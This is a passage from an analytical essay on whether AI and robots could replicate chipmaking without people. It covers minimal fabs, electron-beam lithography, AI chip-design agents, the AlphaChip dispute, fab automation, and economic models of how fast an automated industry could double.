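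His group has made more progress with motors than with tubes. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) reports a prototype 3D-printed electric motor that still needs some assembly by hand. The group had not yet printed the tube components. Even the finished system would need some chemicals from Earth, and Ellery's slides list sodium chloride as one of them. Tubes may eventually control simple lunar machinery without imported chips, but nothing Ellery has built comes close to running the AI needed to manage that machinery.

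### Japan's minimal fab

Researchers in Japan have shrunk the factory while still using silicon. Their minimal fab, which began at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, uses wafers only 12.5 millimetres across. Each manufacturing step has its own cabinet, about 30 centimetres wide and 1.4 metres tall. The wafer travels between cabinets in a sealed capsule, so the room doesn't have to be clean. An array of tiny movable mirrors projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, which removes the need for a mask. Companies sell these machines, and researchers have made working circuits with them.

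Features are usually about a micrometre wide, roughly what the industry could print in the late 1980s. A processor of that period had about 700,000 transistors per square centimetre, and one of these wafers has about a square centimetre of usable area. Matching the transistor count of one 8800 chip would take about 1,000 wafers, and the transistors would be much slower. Wafers like these could supply controllers for motors, valves and sensors, but they are not a practical way to build an AI accelerator.

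The minimal fab is evidence that a chip factory doesn't have to cost billions, but it was designed for small orders, not for closure. Its owner buys the wafers, gases and photoresist, as well as the cabinets, which contain pumps, lamps, motors and chips of their own. Making a machine smaller doesn't reduce the number of parts it needs, and a replicator would have to make all of these parts and materials itself.

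### Drawing circuits with electrons

An electron beam can draw much finer patterns, also without a mask. Magnetic lenses focus the beam to a spot a few nanometres wide, electric fields steer it across the resist, and a shutter switches it on and off. Mask makers already draw patterns this way. A replicator that wrote directly on wafers would need neither masks nor EUV optics.

The drawback is speed, because a lithography machine prints a whole area at once while the beam draws one spot at a time. A wafer with a radius of 150 mm has an area of about 70,700 mm². If each spot, or pixel, is a square 10 nm wide, one layer contains

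π × (150 mm)<sup>2</sup> / (10 nm)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 7.07 × 10<sup>14</sup> pixels

At a billion pixels a second, that takes 707,000 seconds, or about eight days. A chip with 60 such layers would spend 16 months under the beam. An optical machine can expose more than 100 wafers an hour.

Blurring limits how fast a single beam can write. Each pixel needs enough electrons to expose the resist reliably, so a faster beam has to carry more current, but electrons repel one another, and more current blurs the beam. Dividing the current among many beams eases this problem, and the writing time falls in proportion to the number of beams. With 200 beams, each still writing a billion pixels a second, a layer takes about an hour. Fast computers must then supply 200 billion on-off instructions, or about 25 gigabytes of data, every second.

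Larger pixels and smaller wafers help just as much.

| Pixel width | 300 mm wafer, one beam | 300 mm wafer, 200 beams | 12.5 mm wafer, one beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 8 days | 59 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 50 nm | 8 hours | 2.4 minutes | 49 seconds |

The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication sells mask writers with 262,144 beams, each much slower than the single beam in this example. The Dutch company Mapper spent years developing a machine with thousands of beams for writing on wafers, but it went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents. Chipmakers want to process many wafers an hour, and competing optical machines could do that. The low speed of electron beams would be less of a drawback for a replicator that didn't need to make chips quickly.

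It would still have to make the high-voltage supplies, vacuum pumps, precision stages and, in a multi-beam machine, the chip full of tiny shutters that controls the beams. Electron beams also replace only the printing step, so it would still need machines for deposition, etching, doping and cleaning.

### The Autofac and its starter pack

The Autofac is a proposed machine, which nobody has built, that would copy almost everything in itself except its chips. Its designer describes a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighing 50 kilograms and full of robot arms and small machine tools. Someone would feed in steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac would build a second shed with the same tools inside.

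The designer expects a copy to take about five weeks. A machinist would need about a year to make the equipment for a machine shop. Tools at a fifth of the usual size have a fifth as far to move, which saves a factor of five, and working around the clock saves another four. The robots are clumsier than a person, so the designer doubles the result:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years

The materials an Autofac needs are, by weight, 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. The last 2% comes in a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, which includes all the electronics. The AI runs in a remote data centre, connects to the shed by WiFi, and requests human help when it gets stuck.

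The designer imagines sending one Autofac to Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic and having a thousand after a year and a billion after three. By then the machines would be making their own steel and wind turbines, but they would have used a billion starter packs, about half of them in the last five weeks. That is 100 million packs a week, about four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones. If one accelerator could serve 100 Autofacs, a billion Autofacs would also need 10 million accelerators.

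So the Autofac is a design for fast growth in metalworking, and the import formula still limits how far that growth can go. Its simplifications also make it less productive, because it uses steel in place of the plastics and carbide cutting tools that save factories money or time. Running the AI elsewhere is still sensible, since a thousand sheds can share one computer and the small machines don't each have to contain the part that is hardest to make. But copying the sheds doesn't add to the computing power that controls them.

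### Smaller hands and molecular assemblers

In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested a way to reach very small scales with ordinary machinery. An operator would use quarter-size mechanical hands to build tools and a second pair of hands a quarter the size of the first. Ten such steps shrink everything by a factor of 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, so metre-sized equipment would end up about a micrometre across. Each generation has to make parts more precise than its own, or the errors grow relative to the size of the machine. The relative importance of friction, gravity and adhesion between surfaces also changes with scale, so the machines would need to be redesigned as they shrink.

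According to Foresight Institute's *Feynman’s Path to Nanotech (part 3)*, nobody had attempted this path or even studied it properly. The essay attributes this partly to a "giggle factor", since people are used to factories far bigger and more complicated than their products. The design problem is also circular, as the NASA team found, because the factory is its own product and every change to it alters what it has to make. The essay suggests starting with a 3D printer, a milling machine and a pair of remote-controlled hands, and seeing how much of themselves they can make. It counts RepRap as about a quarter of a replicator, because the printer makes about half its parts and making parts is only half the job.

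Feynman's hands would get their control signals from the operator and, at least at first, their materials and electronics from outside. Very small hands would not automatically be able to make chips, because a transistor depends on chemistry as well as shape, including the purity of its silicon and the location of its dopant atoms.

In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position and bond them together a few atoms at a time. The same equipment could build computers, motors and more assemblers from a short list of simple chemicals. If it worked, it would remove most of the closure problem, because making a chip would require no special factory.

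Assemblers would have to work in vast numbers. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, and one assembler placing a million atoms a second would take 1.6 billion years to place them all. Drexler's early proposals therefore relied on assemblers that copied themselves, while his later ones put many tiny machines inside a factory.

The chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. They are made of atoms themselves, so there isn't room for enough of them around the reaction, and the atom they are holding may stick to them. Ellery notes that living things avoid these problems with enzymes, which recognise molecules by shape and work in a liquid. He also cites a molecular machine from 2017 that switches between two active sites to control which product it makes, and takes it as a sign that replication at this scale is feasible.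 That seems too hopeful, because chemists supply the machine with its ingredients and it makes small molecules rather than copies of itself. Smalley's objection doesn't rule out every design, but nobody has yet built Drexler's general-purpose assembler.

### Cells and brains

Organisms are the best evidence that a replicator doesn't need a chip fab. A bacterium makes all the molecules that control it, and an animal grows its nervous system from a single cell. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on roughly 20 watts, and building it requires no clean room, mask or silicon purified to one part in a billion.

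Ellery (2022) lists 11 elements that make up almost all of a human body, plus traces of 14 others. These materials are ordinary, but he adds that organising them is "another matter entirely". Cells do much of this organising by making thousands of different proteins with one kind of machine, the ribosome, from the same 20 or so building blocks. To make a new protein, a cell usually needs new instructions but little extra equipment, whereas a lunar factory would need much more equipment to make chips as well as its other products. Ribosomes are also partly protein, so they help to make their own parts.

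Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, looks to biology for lessons in designing a lunar replicator. One difficulty is that a 3D printer is much less versatile than a ribosome. The proteins a ribosome makes fold into shape by themselves and may then act as motors, sensors or switches, while printed parts usually need machining, wiring and assembly.

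Cells also need imports. Human cells get theirs from food, most of which comes from other organisms. Plants make their own organic molecules from air, water and minerals, using sunlight, so the living world as a whole has very high closure.

Organisms show that a thinking replicator is physically possible. They make copies of themselves that contain their own controllers, and some of those controllers are brains. A thinking replicator therefore doesn't have to contain anything like TSMC's supply chain.

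The brain's existence leaves open whether engineers can design a system that grows its own computer, or how long that would take. Evolution took billions of years and didn't require any understanding of the designs it produced. The brain also doesn't show that a robot could grow an electronic computer, because cells don't make silicon transistors and neurons work very differently from accelerators. Engineers might adapt living cells instead of imitating them, but they don't fully understand even simple cells. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California reduced a bacterium's genome to 473 genes. The cell could still reproduce, but the researchers didn't know what 149 of the genes did. They had started from a natural genome and put the reduced version into an existing cell, which supplied the first ribosomes. With so few genes, the cell also had to get many of its nutrients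 ready-made from the liquid it grew in.

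## How much of chipmaking AI and robots can do

A replicator that uses silicon chips would have to take over the work people now do in fabs and the factories that supply them. People design the chips, develop the manufacturing process, operate the fab, maintain and repair its machines, build and install new machines, and make the components of those machines. Software already does a large part of chip design and fab operation, but people still do most of the work of repairing, installing and building the machines.

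### Designing the chip

Conventional software has done much of the work of chip design for decades. Engineers decide what to build and describe what the circuit should do in a hardware description language, which looks like a programming language. Software then turns the description into logic gates, places the gates, and routes the wires between them. Engineers also check the description. According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), checking often takes more than half of the budget because a single production attempt can cost tens of millions of dollars and nobody can fix a bug in a finished chip.

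AI agents now do some of the engineers' work too. Krishna and his co-authors at Verkor, a company that develops a chip-designing agent, gave the agent a 219-word list of requirements for a small processor, along with manuals and a simulator called Spike. By the company's account, the agent worked for 12 hours without help and produced several versions of the processor as finished layout files. The best had a clock speed of 1.48 GHz, below the required 1.6 GHz. Its benchmark score was roughly that of an Intel laptop chip from 2011.

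The agent checked its design by running test programs on a simulation of it and comparing the results with Spike's. In one test, the third value the processor stored was wrong. The agent traced the error to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and should have discarded it but ran it instead.

All of this happened in software. The layout follows the rules of ASAP7, an academic imitation of a 7 nm process. No fab uses ASAP7, so manufacturing the processor would require redoing the layout for a real process. The processor is also tiny, at about 2,800 square micrometres without its memory caches. The main chip of a large AI accelerator is about 285,000 times as big, although the difference in difficulty is smaller than that because an accelerator repeats the same blocks many times. Verkor has since claimed to have built, in 80 hours, an accelerator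 for running AI models, according to the title of a paper that *CHIA* (2026) cites.

Another project, *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), went further and ran its agents' processors on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. The agents did the detailed design and testing. A person set the goals, approved the work, decided when to stop and suggested the main ideas, such as executing several instructions at once. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), a person had to help an agent debug a few simple processors, and the paper also concludes that a human architect should stay involved. Verkor claims more autonomy than either paper, but it has a product to promote, and it chose a type of processor that appears in many textbooks.

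### The dispute over AlphaChip

The best-known AI system for chip design, Google's AlphaChip, does only one step. It places macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, on the area of the chip. It puts them down one at a time, and other software then arranges the smaller cells around them. The finished arrangement gets a score that stands in for the quality of the chip:

cost = wire length + a × density + b × congestion

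The weights a and b set how much crowded cells and crowded wiring add to the cost. AlphaChip learns by trial and error to minimize that cost. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, its developers claimed that it produced layouts in less than six hours that were at least as good as those of human experts in power use, performance and area.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, dispute this. They compared AlphaChip with human experts and with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with any arrangement and makes random changes, such as swapping two blocks. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. It also accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

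e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. Early on, the program accepts many bad moves and so avoids getting stuck in a mediocre arrangement. Later it accepts almost none.

An earlier version of the comparison had also favoured annealing. In 2024, AlphaChip's developers objected that the critics had not trained AlphaChip on other chips beforehand, had used too little computing power, may have stopped training too early, and had tested it on outdated process nodes. For the new version, Cheng and colleagues used Google's own pre-trained model, doubled the usual amount of training, raised the number of data-collecting programs from 26 to 256, and added 7 nm test cases. Annealing and the human experts still did better than AlphaChip, with far less computing.

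Cheng and colleagues are a party to this dispute, but they have published their data and scripts. They say Google had not fully released its own data and code as of November 2025. Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its accelerators. If so, the layouts are good enough for real chips, but they may be no better than those another method would have produced. Later research still treats expert quality as a goal. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) says that AlphaChip needs too many trials to learn and proposes learning from experts' layouts instead.

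Hardware replication hardly depends on whether AlphaChip or annealing produces better layouts, because both are programs. If human experts are still better than either, a replicator without those experts would still get chips, but they would be somewhat slower or use more power.

### Developing the process

A layout specifies a chip's pattern, but process engineers still have to find the temperatures, pressures, gas flows and times for every step of making it. In 2023, researchers at Lam Research, an American company that makes etching machines, reported in *Nature* on a contest between engineers and algorithms to find settings for etching a deep, narrow hole of a given shape in a simulated machine. Every experiment cost the players money. Experienced engineers made faster progress at the start, while the algorithms were much cheaper at the fine tuning near the end. Having an expert start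 the work and an algorithm finish it cost half as much as having the expert do it alone.

The contest covered one step on a simulated machine, and a real process has about a thousand steps that affect one another. But the algorithms started with no knowledge of etching. Today's language models were trained on much of the published literature and might do better at the rough early stage. They would still need test wafers to learn what lowers the yield, and those take months to go through the fab.

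### Running the fab

Machines already do nearly all the carrying in a modern fab, and in normal production nobody needs to touch a wafer. Wafers travel in sealed boxes that hold up to 25 of them. Small vehicles on ceiling rails pick up the boxes and lower them onto the next machine, where a robot arm takes out the wafers. Scheduling software controls which box goes where.

Software also corrects the machines as they drift, a technique called run-to-run control. Suppose an etching machine normally removes 2 nm per second and has to cut 100 nm deep. The software sets the etching time in seconds to

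t = (100 − d) / 2

where d is its current estimate of the machine's error in nanometres. After each wafer, a measuring tool finds the actual error e, and the software updates its estimate:

new d = 0.3 × e + 0.7 × old d

At first d is 0 and t is 50 seconds. If the machine starts to cut 4 nm too little, e is −4, so d becomes −1.2 and the next wafer is cut for 50.6 seconds. That wafer comes out 2.8 nm too shallow. The error shrinks by 30% with each wafer and is 0.7 nm after five corrections. The software corrects only part of the error each time so that one bad measurement doesn't change t too much.

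This works as long as changing the etch time can make up for the problem, but it doesn't repair the cause, such as a leaking valve or worn part. Other software monitors the sensors and stops the machine when readings are unusual. A technician then usually has to open the machine.

That's why a fab that moves its wafers automatically still can't run unattended. Suppose it has 1,000 machines and each needs a person once every 200 hours on average. Technicians get five calls an hour, day and night. If each call takes one technician four hours, 20 technicians are at work at any moment. If they all went home, more than a tenth of the machines would stop within a day, and production could stop much sooner because some steps depend on only a few machines. People also deal with problems in the supply of chemicals, water and power. Korean press reports from around the start of 2024 said Samsung was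 aiming for fabs that need no human labour by 2030.

### Maintenance and repair

Much of this maintenance is predictable. Residue builds up inside etching chambers and parts wear out, so technicians regularly open the chambers, clean them, replace parts, and reseal them. In December 2024 Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a mobile base that does some of these jobs on certain Lam etching machines. For example, it can tighten the bolts of a vacuum seal or position a replacement part more precisely than a person. Lam said several advanced fabs were already using it. A technician or engineer operates the robot, which does jobs that Lam has prepared in advance, and it is much harder to prepare for finding and fixing an unexpected fault.

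A repair robot would have to learn many tasks, some of them at short notice. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let AI agents do most of the teaching. The team, from NVIDIA and two American universities, built eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own AI agent. The agent writes control software, tries it on the robot, studies what went wrong, and revises it. To help set up each task, people record a few minutes of successes and failures and judge the agent's methods for scoring attempts and resetting the scene. After that, the agents practise without human help and copy good ideas from one another.

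The robots learned to push a T-shaped block into position, insert pins into 4 mm holes, and cut a zip tie, with a reported success rate of 99%. They also learned to plug a graphics card into a motherboard, for which the paper reports a "high success rate" but gives no number. All three AI systems tested could push the block into place in simulation, but two failed with a real one. Eight robot stations working together mastered pin insertion in about 40 minutes, while a single station took more than an hour and a half, although the larger group used a disproportionate amount of AI computing.

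The 99% figure allows for eight retries. If eight attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)<sup>8</sup>

which reaches 99% when p is only 44%. The real attempts aren't independent, because the robot can see how the last one failed, so this doesn't reveal how often the robots succeeded on the first try. Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that recovering from mistakes is a useful skill. But a failed attempt inside a chipmaking machine may scratch a seal or release particles that ruin the next wafers. A repair also consists of many actions in a row. If each of 50 actions succeeds 99% of the time, even with retries, the whole repair succeeds only about 61% of the time.

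Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls the examples "suggestive at best" in *Import AI 463*. He points out that such a system can practise only tasks that it can score and reset automatically. The robots can easily pull out a pin and start again, but to practise repairing a vacuum pump they would need a supply of broken pumps, or a way to break them realistically, and a leak test to check each repair.

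ENPIRE is a laboratory demonstration, and hours of success in a laboratory are weak evidence that robots could work reliably for years in production. The robots that do work reliably for years mostly repeat the same motions, such as welding car bodies or placing components on circuit boards. Humanoid robots have started on similar work. The American company Figure has used them for one simple task at a BMW factory in South Carolina, and said in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts there over about 11 months.

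### Building the machines and their parts

Building chipmaking machines is harder to automate than building cars, partly because factories make so few of them. ASML ships only a few dozen EUV machines a year. The first of its newest model to reach a customer arrived in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers took roughly six months to assemble it. A company that makes millions of identical products can afford to design a robot for every motion, but for a few dozen machines that keep changing, employing skilled people is usually cheaper. Robots that learn a new task in an hour could change this, so experiments like ENPIRE are more relevant to toolmaking than their simple tasks suggest.

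Automation has gone further with the components. Computer-controlled machine tools can cut metal parts overnight with nobody present, if someone has loaded the metal and set up the job. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build other robots since the early 2000s, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. This is probably the closest industry has come to robots building robots, but FANUC buys its robots' chips. At Zeiss, computers control much of the EUV mirror polishing, though specialists still develop the methods and deal with surfaces that come out wrong.

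### Terafab and other plans to combine the stages

Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory in Texas, would make processors and memory, package and test them, and produce its own masks, all in one building, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project to make chips, memory*. Musk claims that no other facility can do all of this.

Construction of the $16.8 billion first phase of Elon Musk's Terafab chip factory began in October 2026, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Photographs in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) show new buildings going up on the site by the end of November. The factory has not yet made any chips. The first phase is supposed to create at least 3,000 jobs, so even this new factory is expected to need human workers.

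A smaller research fab near Austin is supposed to speed up development. Musk wants it to make and test about ten chip designs a year, or one about every five weeks, changing the masks and trying again without sending anything to another site. If a wafer takes three months to go through the fab, two or three designs would be in production at once, and engineers would have to start each one before seeing results from the previous one. To learn from each design before starting the next, they would need to get test wafers through much faster than usual.

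Terafab will buy its machines, at least at first. Its suppliers include ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, and its manufacturing process comes from Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). Unofficial sources cited in the article expect the first EUV machine in mid-2027. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, considers access to these machines a basic bottleneck for any newcomer, Jacobs (2026) reports in *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*.

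Musk also says Tesla will start with conventional chipmaking equipment, modify it to increase output, and eventually build custom machines for the steps that hold up production, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Wants Tesla, SpaceX To Test 10 Chip Designs A Year*. He added that he has "no idea how to make chips" yet and that it might take quite a few years. His ambition covers only selected machines, and there is no public plan to make the full set or the parts inside them.

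Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, also plans to combine highly automated chipmaking with packaging, but it too buys its equipment, including EUV machines from ASML. China's national effort covers more of the toolmaking, but it is meant to replace foreign suppliers rather than human workers.

The table shows how far automation has come in each kind of work. "None known" means there seems to be no public demonstration of machines doing the whole task alone. Companies may have achieved more in private.

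| Task | Automation | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a circuit description into a layout | Automated | Set the goals and fix problems the software can't solve |
| Calculating mask patterns | Automated | Develop the models and check difficult cases |
| Moving wafers between machines | Automated | Repair the transport system |
| Correcting known kinds of drift | Automated | Choose the limits and investigate new faults |
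| Writing and checking a circuit description | Partly automated | Choose the goals, guide larger designs and approve the result |
| Developing a manufacturing process | Partly automated | Choose materials and methods, and find the causes of low yield |
| Routine maintenance | Partly automated | Operate the robots and do most of the jobs by hand |
| Making machine components | Partly automated | Set up jobs, and make and inspect unusual parts |
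| Repairing unexpected faults | None known | Find the fault, open the machine, fix it and test it |
| Assembling and installing a lithography machine | None known | Nearly all of the assembly, connection and adjustment |
| Running an advanced fab with nobody on site | None known | Maintenance, repairs and decisions when something goes wrong |

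## How fast chip-making machines could multiply

If robots learned to do all the repair, installation and toolmaking that people still do in the chip industry, the industry could copy itself without people. A singularity would also require the copying to be fast. Estimates of the industry's doubling time range from a few months to more than four years, largely because they start from different assumptions about how much work machines can already do.

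### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data behind the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so each new chip is better. Hardware replication would in practice take the form of the third, the chip production loop, in which AI and robots do the work of making more chips, from mining the materials to building and running the fabs.

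Each loop has a built-in delay. Training a leading AI model takes about three months. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but making as many new chips as already exist might take about a year, judging by Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has recently doubled about once a year. Expanding production eventually requires new fabs, which take years to build.

The table gives Davidson and colleagues' estimates for each loop by itself. Progress accelerates if doubling the effort put into a loop more than doubles its output. "Effective computing power" counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

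| Loop | Delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible increase in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | 10 trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 1 million times |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 100,000 times on Earth |

The slowest loop has the best chance of accelerating because production is easier to scale up than research. Twice as many robots can build twice as many fabs, and if they also get slightly better at it, output more than doubles. Researchers may find each new idea harder to get than the last. But the argument about robots assumes they can make everything a fab contains. If they have to buy mirrors from a company that can't expand, twice as many robots won't build twice as many fabs. The percentages also leave out regulation and conflict.

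Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, since AI companies own the data and the work happens entirely on computers. They expect chip research to come next, because it relies on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists at other companies pass on to their apprentices. Chip production comes last because it involves many kinds of physical work and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

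Self-replicating chip-making machines would matter most if software progress stalled. With more chips, an AI that could no longer find better algorithms could still run more copies of itself or train a larger model. The extra chips might also make new software techniques practical. This may or may not make AI more intelligent, but it could restart growth in computing power after AI had stopped improving its own software. In their analysis of the whole economy, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production so that machines can replicate would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, while automating research alone might not.

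### Growth when factories take time to build

A simple model shows how much construction delays matter. Suppose an automated industry puts all its output into expanding itself. Working at full capacity, it takes P years to produce the equivalent of everything it already has, and each new factory takes another L years to start working. If K(t) is the industry's capacity at time t, the capacity that starts working today comes from what the industry produced L years ago, when it was smaller:

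capacity added per year = K(t − L) / P

If the industry grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e<sup>gL</sup> back then. Dividing both sides by K(t) gives

g × e<sup>gL</sup> = 1 / P

and the doubling time is 0.69 / g. The table gives the doubling time in years.

| P | L = 0 | L = 6 months | L = 1 year | L = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
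| 0.5 years | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| 2 years | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.97 | 2.44 |

With P = 1 and no delay, doubling takes less than a year because new factories help to build later ones. With a two-year delay, it takes about 1.6 years. The delay also reduces the benefit of better machines. Making machines ten times as productive (P = 0.1 instead of 1) cuts the doubling time to a tenth if new factories start working at once, but only to about two-fifths if they take two years to start.

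For chips, L includes the time to build a fab, which has averaged nearly two years worldwide. It also includes the months engineers spend raising the yield, because a new fab adds little until most of its chips work.

### Two routes to one doubling a year

In an analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for growth in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. At first, people would do the physical work. AI could watch workers through cameras, tell them what to do next and reorganise their companies, and many office workers would move into manual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would raise physical output about tenfold, after which further growth would need robots.

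They estimate in two ways how fast the robots could multiply. In both, they assume that the robots and factories are no better than today's, but that AI controls them as well as people control their own bodies.

One way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how long today's factories take to produce as much value as they are worth. American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value that year (the analysis mistakenly gives billions), so this would take about two years. Superhuman planning might make factories two to four times as productive, but new ones take time to build and robots cost money. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

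Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives P, which is 2.1 years, rather than the doubling time. The industry would double in 1.4 years with no construction delay and in about two years with a one-year delay. Treating P as the doubling time is therefore about right for a typical factory.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that matched a very good worker and ran day and night might be worth six times that, or $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn back its cost in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small share of the cost of building its factory, because that cost is spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves about ten times as fast. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate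 to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

They call their work a rough research note and put less weight on the robot method. Their figures also aren't entirely consistent. The main text and Forethought's forum version give a doubling time of one year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

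Neither method treats chips separately. The first uses an average over all of manufacturing. The second uses the price of a robot whose chips come from existing fabs at today's prices. If the number of robots doubled every year, they would soon need more chips than those fabs could supply, and that price would no longer be a good guide to how long it takes to make a robot.

### Fruit flies and faster doublings

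Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up because manufacturers get better with practice. In many industries, costs halve after output doubles a few times. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

This has a striking consequence. Suppose each doubling takes a year at first, and the time halves after every third one. Three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on:

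3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

Mathematically, the number of robots becomes infinite after six years, which is a singularity. This would take two years if the growth rate doubled every time the number of robots doubled, and ten years if it doubled after every fifth doubling. In reality, something would stop the process long before then.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate a limit on how fast robots could multiply. They compare robots with animals that have brains, because bacteria, some of which double within hours, may be too simple to build a whole industry. At 29 °C, a fruit fly develops from egg to adult in a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. In principle, two flies could become about 200 in eight days, doubling in a little over a day. Rats are a more cautious comparison, since they have much larger brains and can double in about six weeks. On this basis, robots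 might eventually double in days or weeks.

The comparison with fruit flies is useful but generous, because a fruit fly eats sugar and protein that other organisms made. In that respect it resembles a robot with an endless supply of finished parts. Duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in about two days in good conditions, is a fairer example of self-sufficiency, though it has no brain.

Robots could get this fast only if they didn't run out of energy first. If 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth powered robots at 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. Learning curves from other industries suggest that this much growth would shorten the doubling time to between a few days and less than a second. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, so learning curves from ordinary industries can't hold over such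 a huge range.

Cheaper robots also don't shorten every delay. A wafer now spends about three months in an advanced fab. Suppose the rest of the industry could produce its own equivalent in under four days (P = 0.01 years), but every new machine still waited three months for its chips. By the same formula, the industry would take 27 days to double. That is still very fast, but without the wait for chips it would take only two and a half days.

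### Binder's calculation for a whole economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, replaced these rough averages with detailed economic data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that show what each of about 400 industries buys from the others (steelmakers buy ore and electricity, for example), how much equipment each industry has, and how quickly that equipment wears out. From these data, he calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if robots did the work and all output went into expansion. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine.

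A made-up economy with two industries shows how this works. Machine makers need $1 of machines and 5 cents of chips for each dollar of yearly output. Chipmakers need $3 of machines and 5 cents of chips. If M and C are the yearly outputs of machines and chips, and both grow at the rate g, then

M = g × (M + 3C)

C = g × (0.05M + 0.05C)

In each equation, an industry's yearly output equals the amount the two industries need for growth. The only positive solution is g = 0.88, with about 4.6 cents of chips for each dollar of machines, and this economy doubles in nine and a half months. Binder solves the same kind of problem with hundreds of equations, and also accounts for wear and the materials each industry uses up.

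The table shows his results for factories that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance. Each row adds a complication to the ones above it.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Equipment takes 1 month to start work and buildings take 6 | 0.59 | 14 months |
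| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots and computers have little effect on the doubling time because Binder expects them to be cheap. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces about 130 workers. The data-centre figure depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and the estimate Binder cites for this has a plausible range of 10,000-fold. But even if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the economy would double in about a year and a half, before accounting for the complications discussed later. Data for other rich countries give similar results.

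In this economy, machinery would rise from 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article for a general audience, Binder (2026) explains that today's economy doesn't already grow this way because extra factories are of little use without workers, and nobody can manufacture workers.

The third part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, allows production methods to change and gets doubling times of four to eight months. An automated factory doesn't need offices or driver's cabs. It also has little reason to buy machines that last thirty years, since an economy that doubled every year would grow a billion-fold in that time. Binder also considers returning to production methods from 1947, which used more workers and less equipment. Those methods could help with steel or aluminium, but no factory in 1947 made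 chips, so he always uses the modern tables for robots and computers.

### Where the chips are in Binder's figures

Binder pays little separate attention to chips in this calculation. The equipment data cover only about 70 broad industries, and he gives each detailed industry its group's average. Chipmaking is grouped with the assembly of computers and instruments. A fab needs far more equipment per dollar of output than an assembly plant, so the calculation probably understates what chips require. Chips make up about half of the equipment in the data centres he models, but data centres account for only 0.5% of the fast-growing economy's output.

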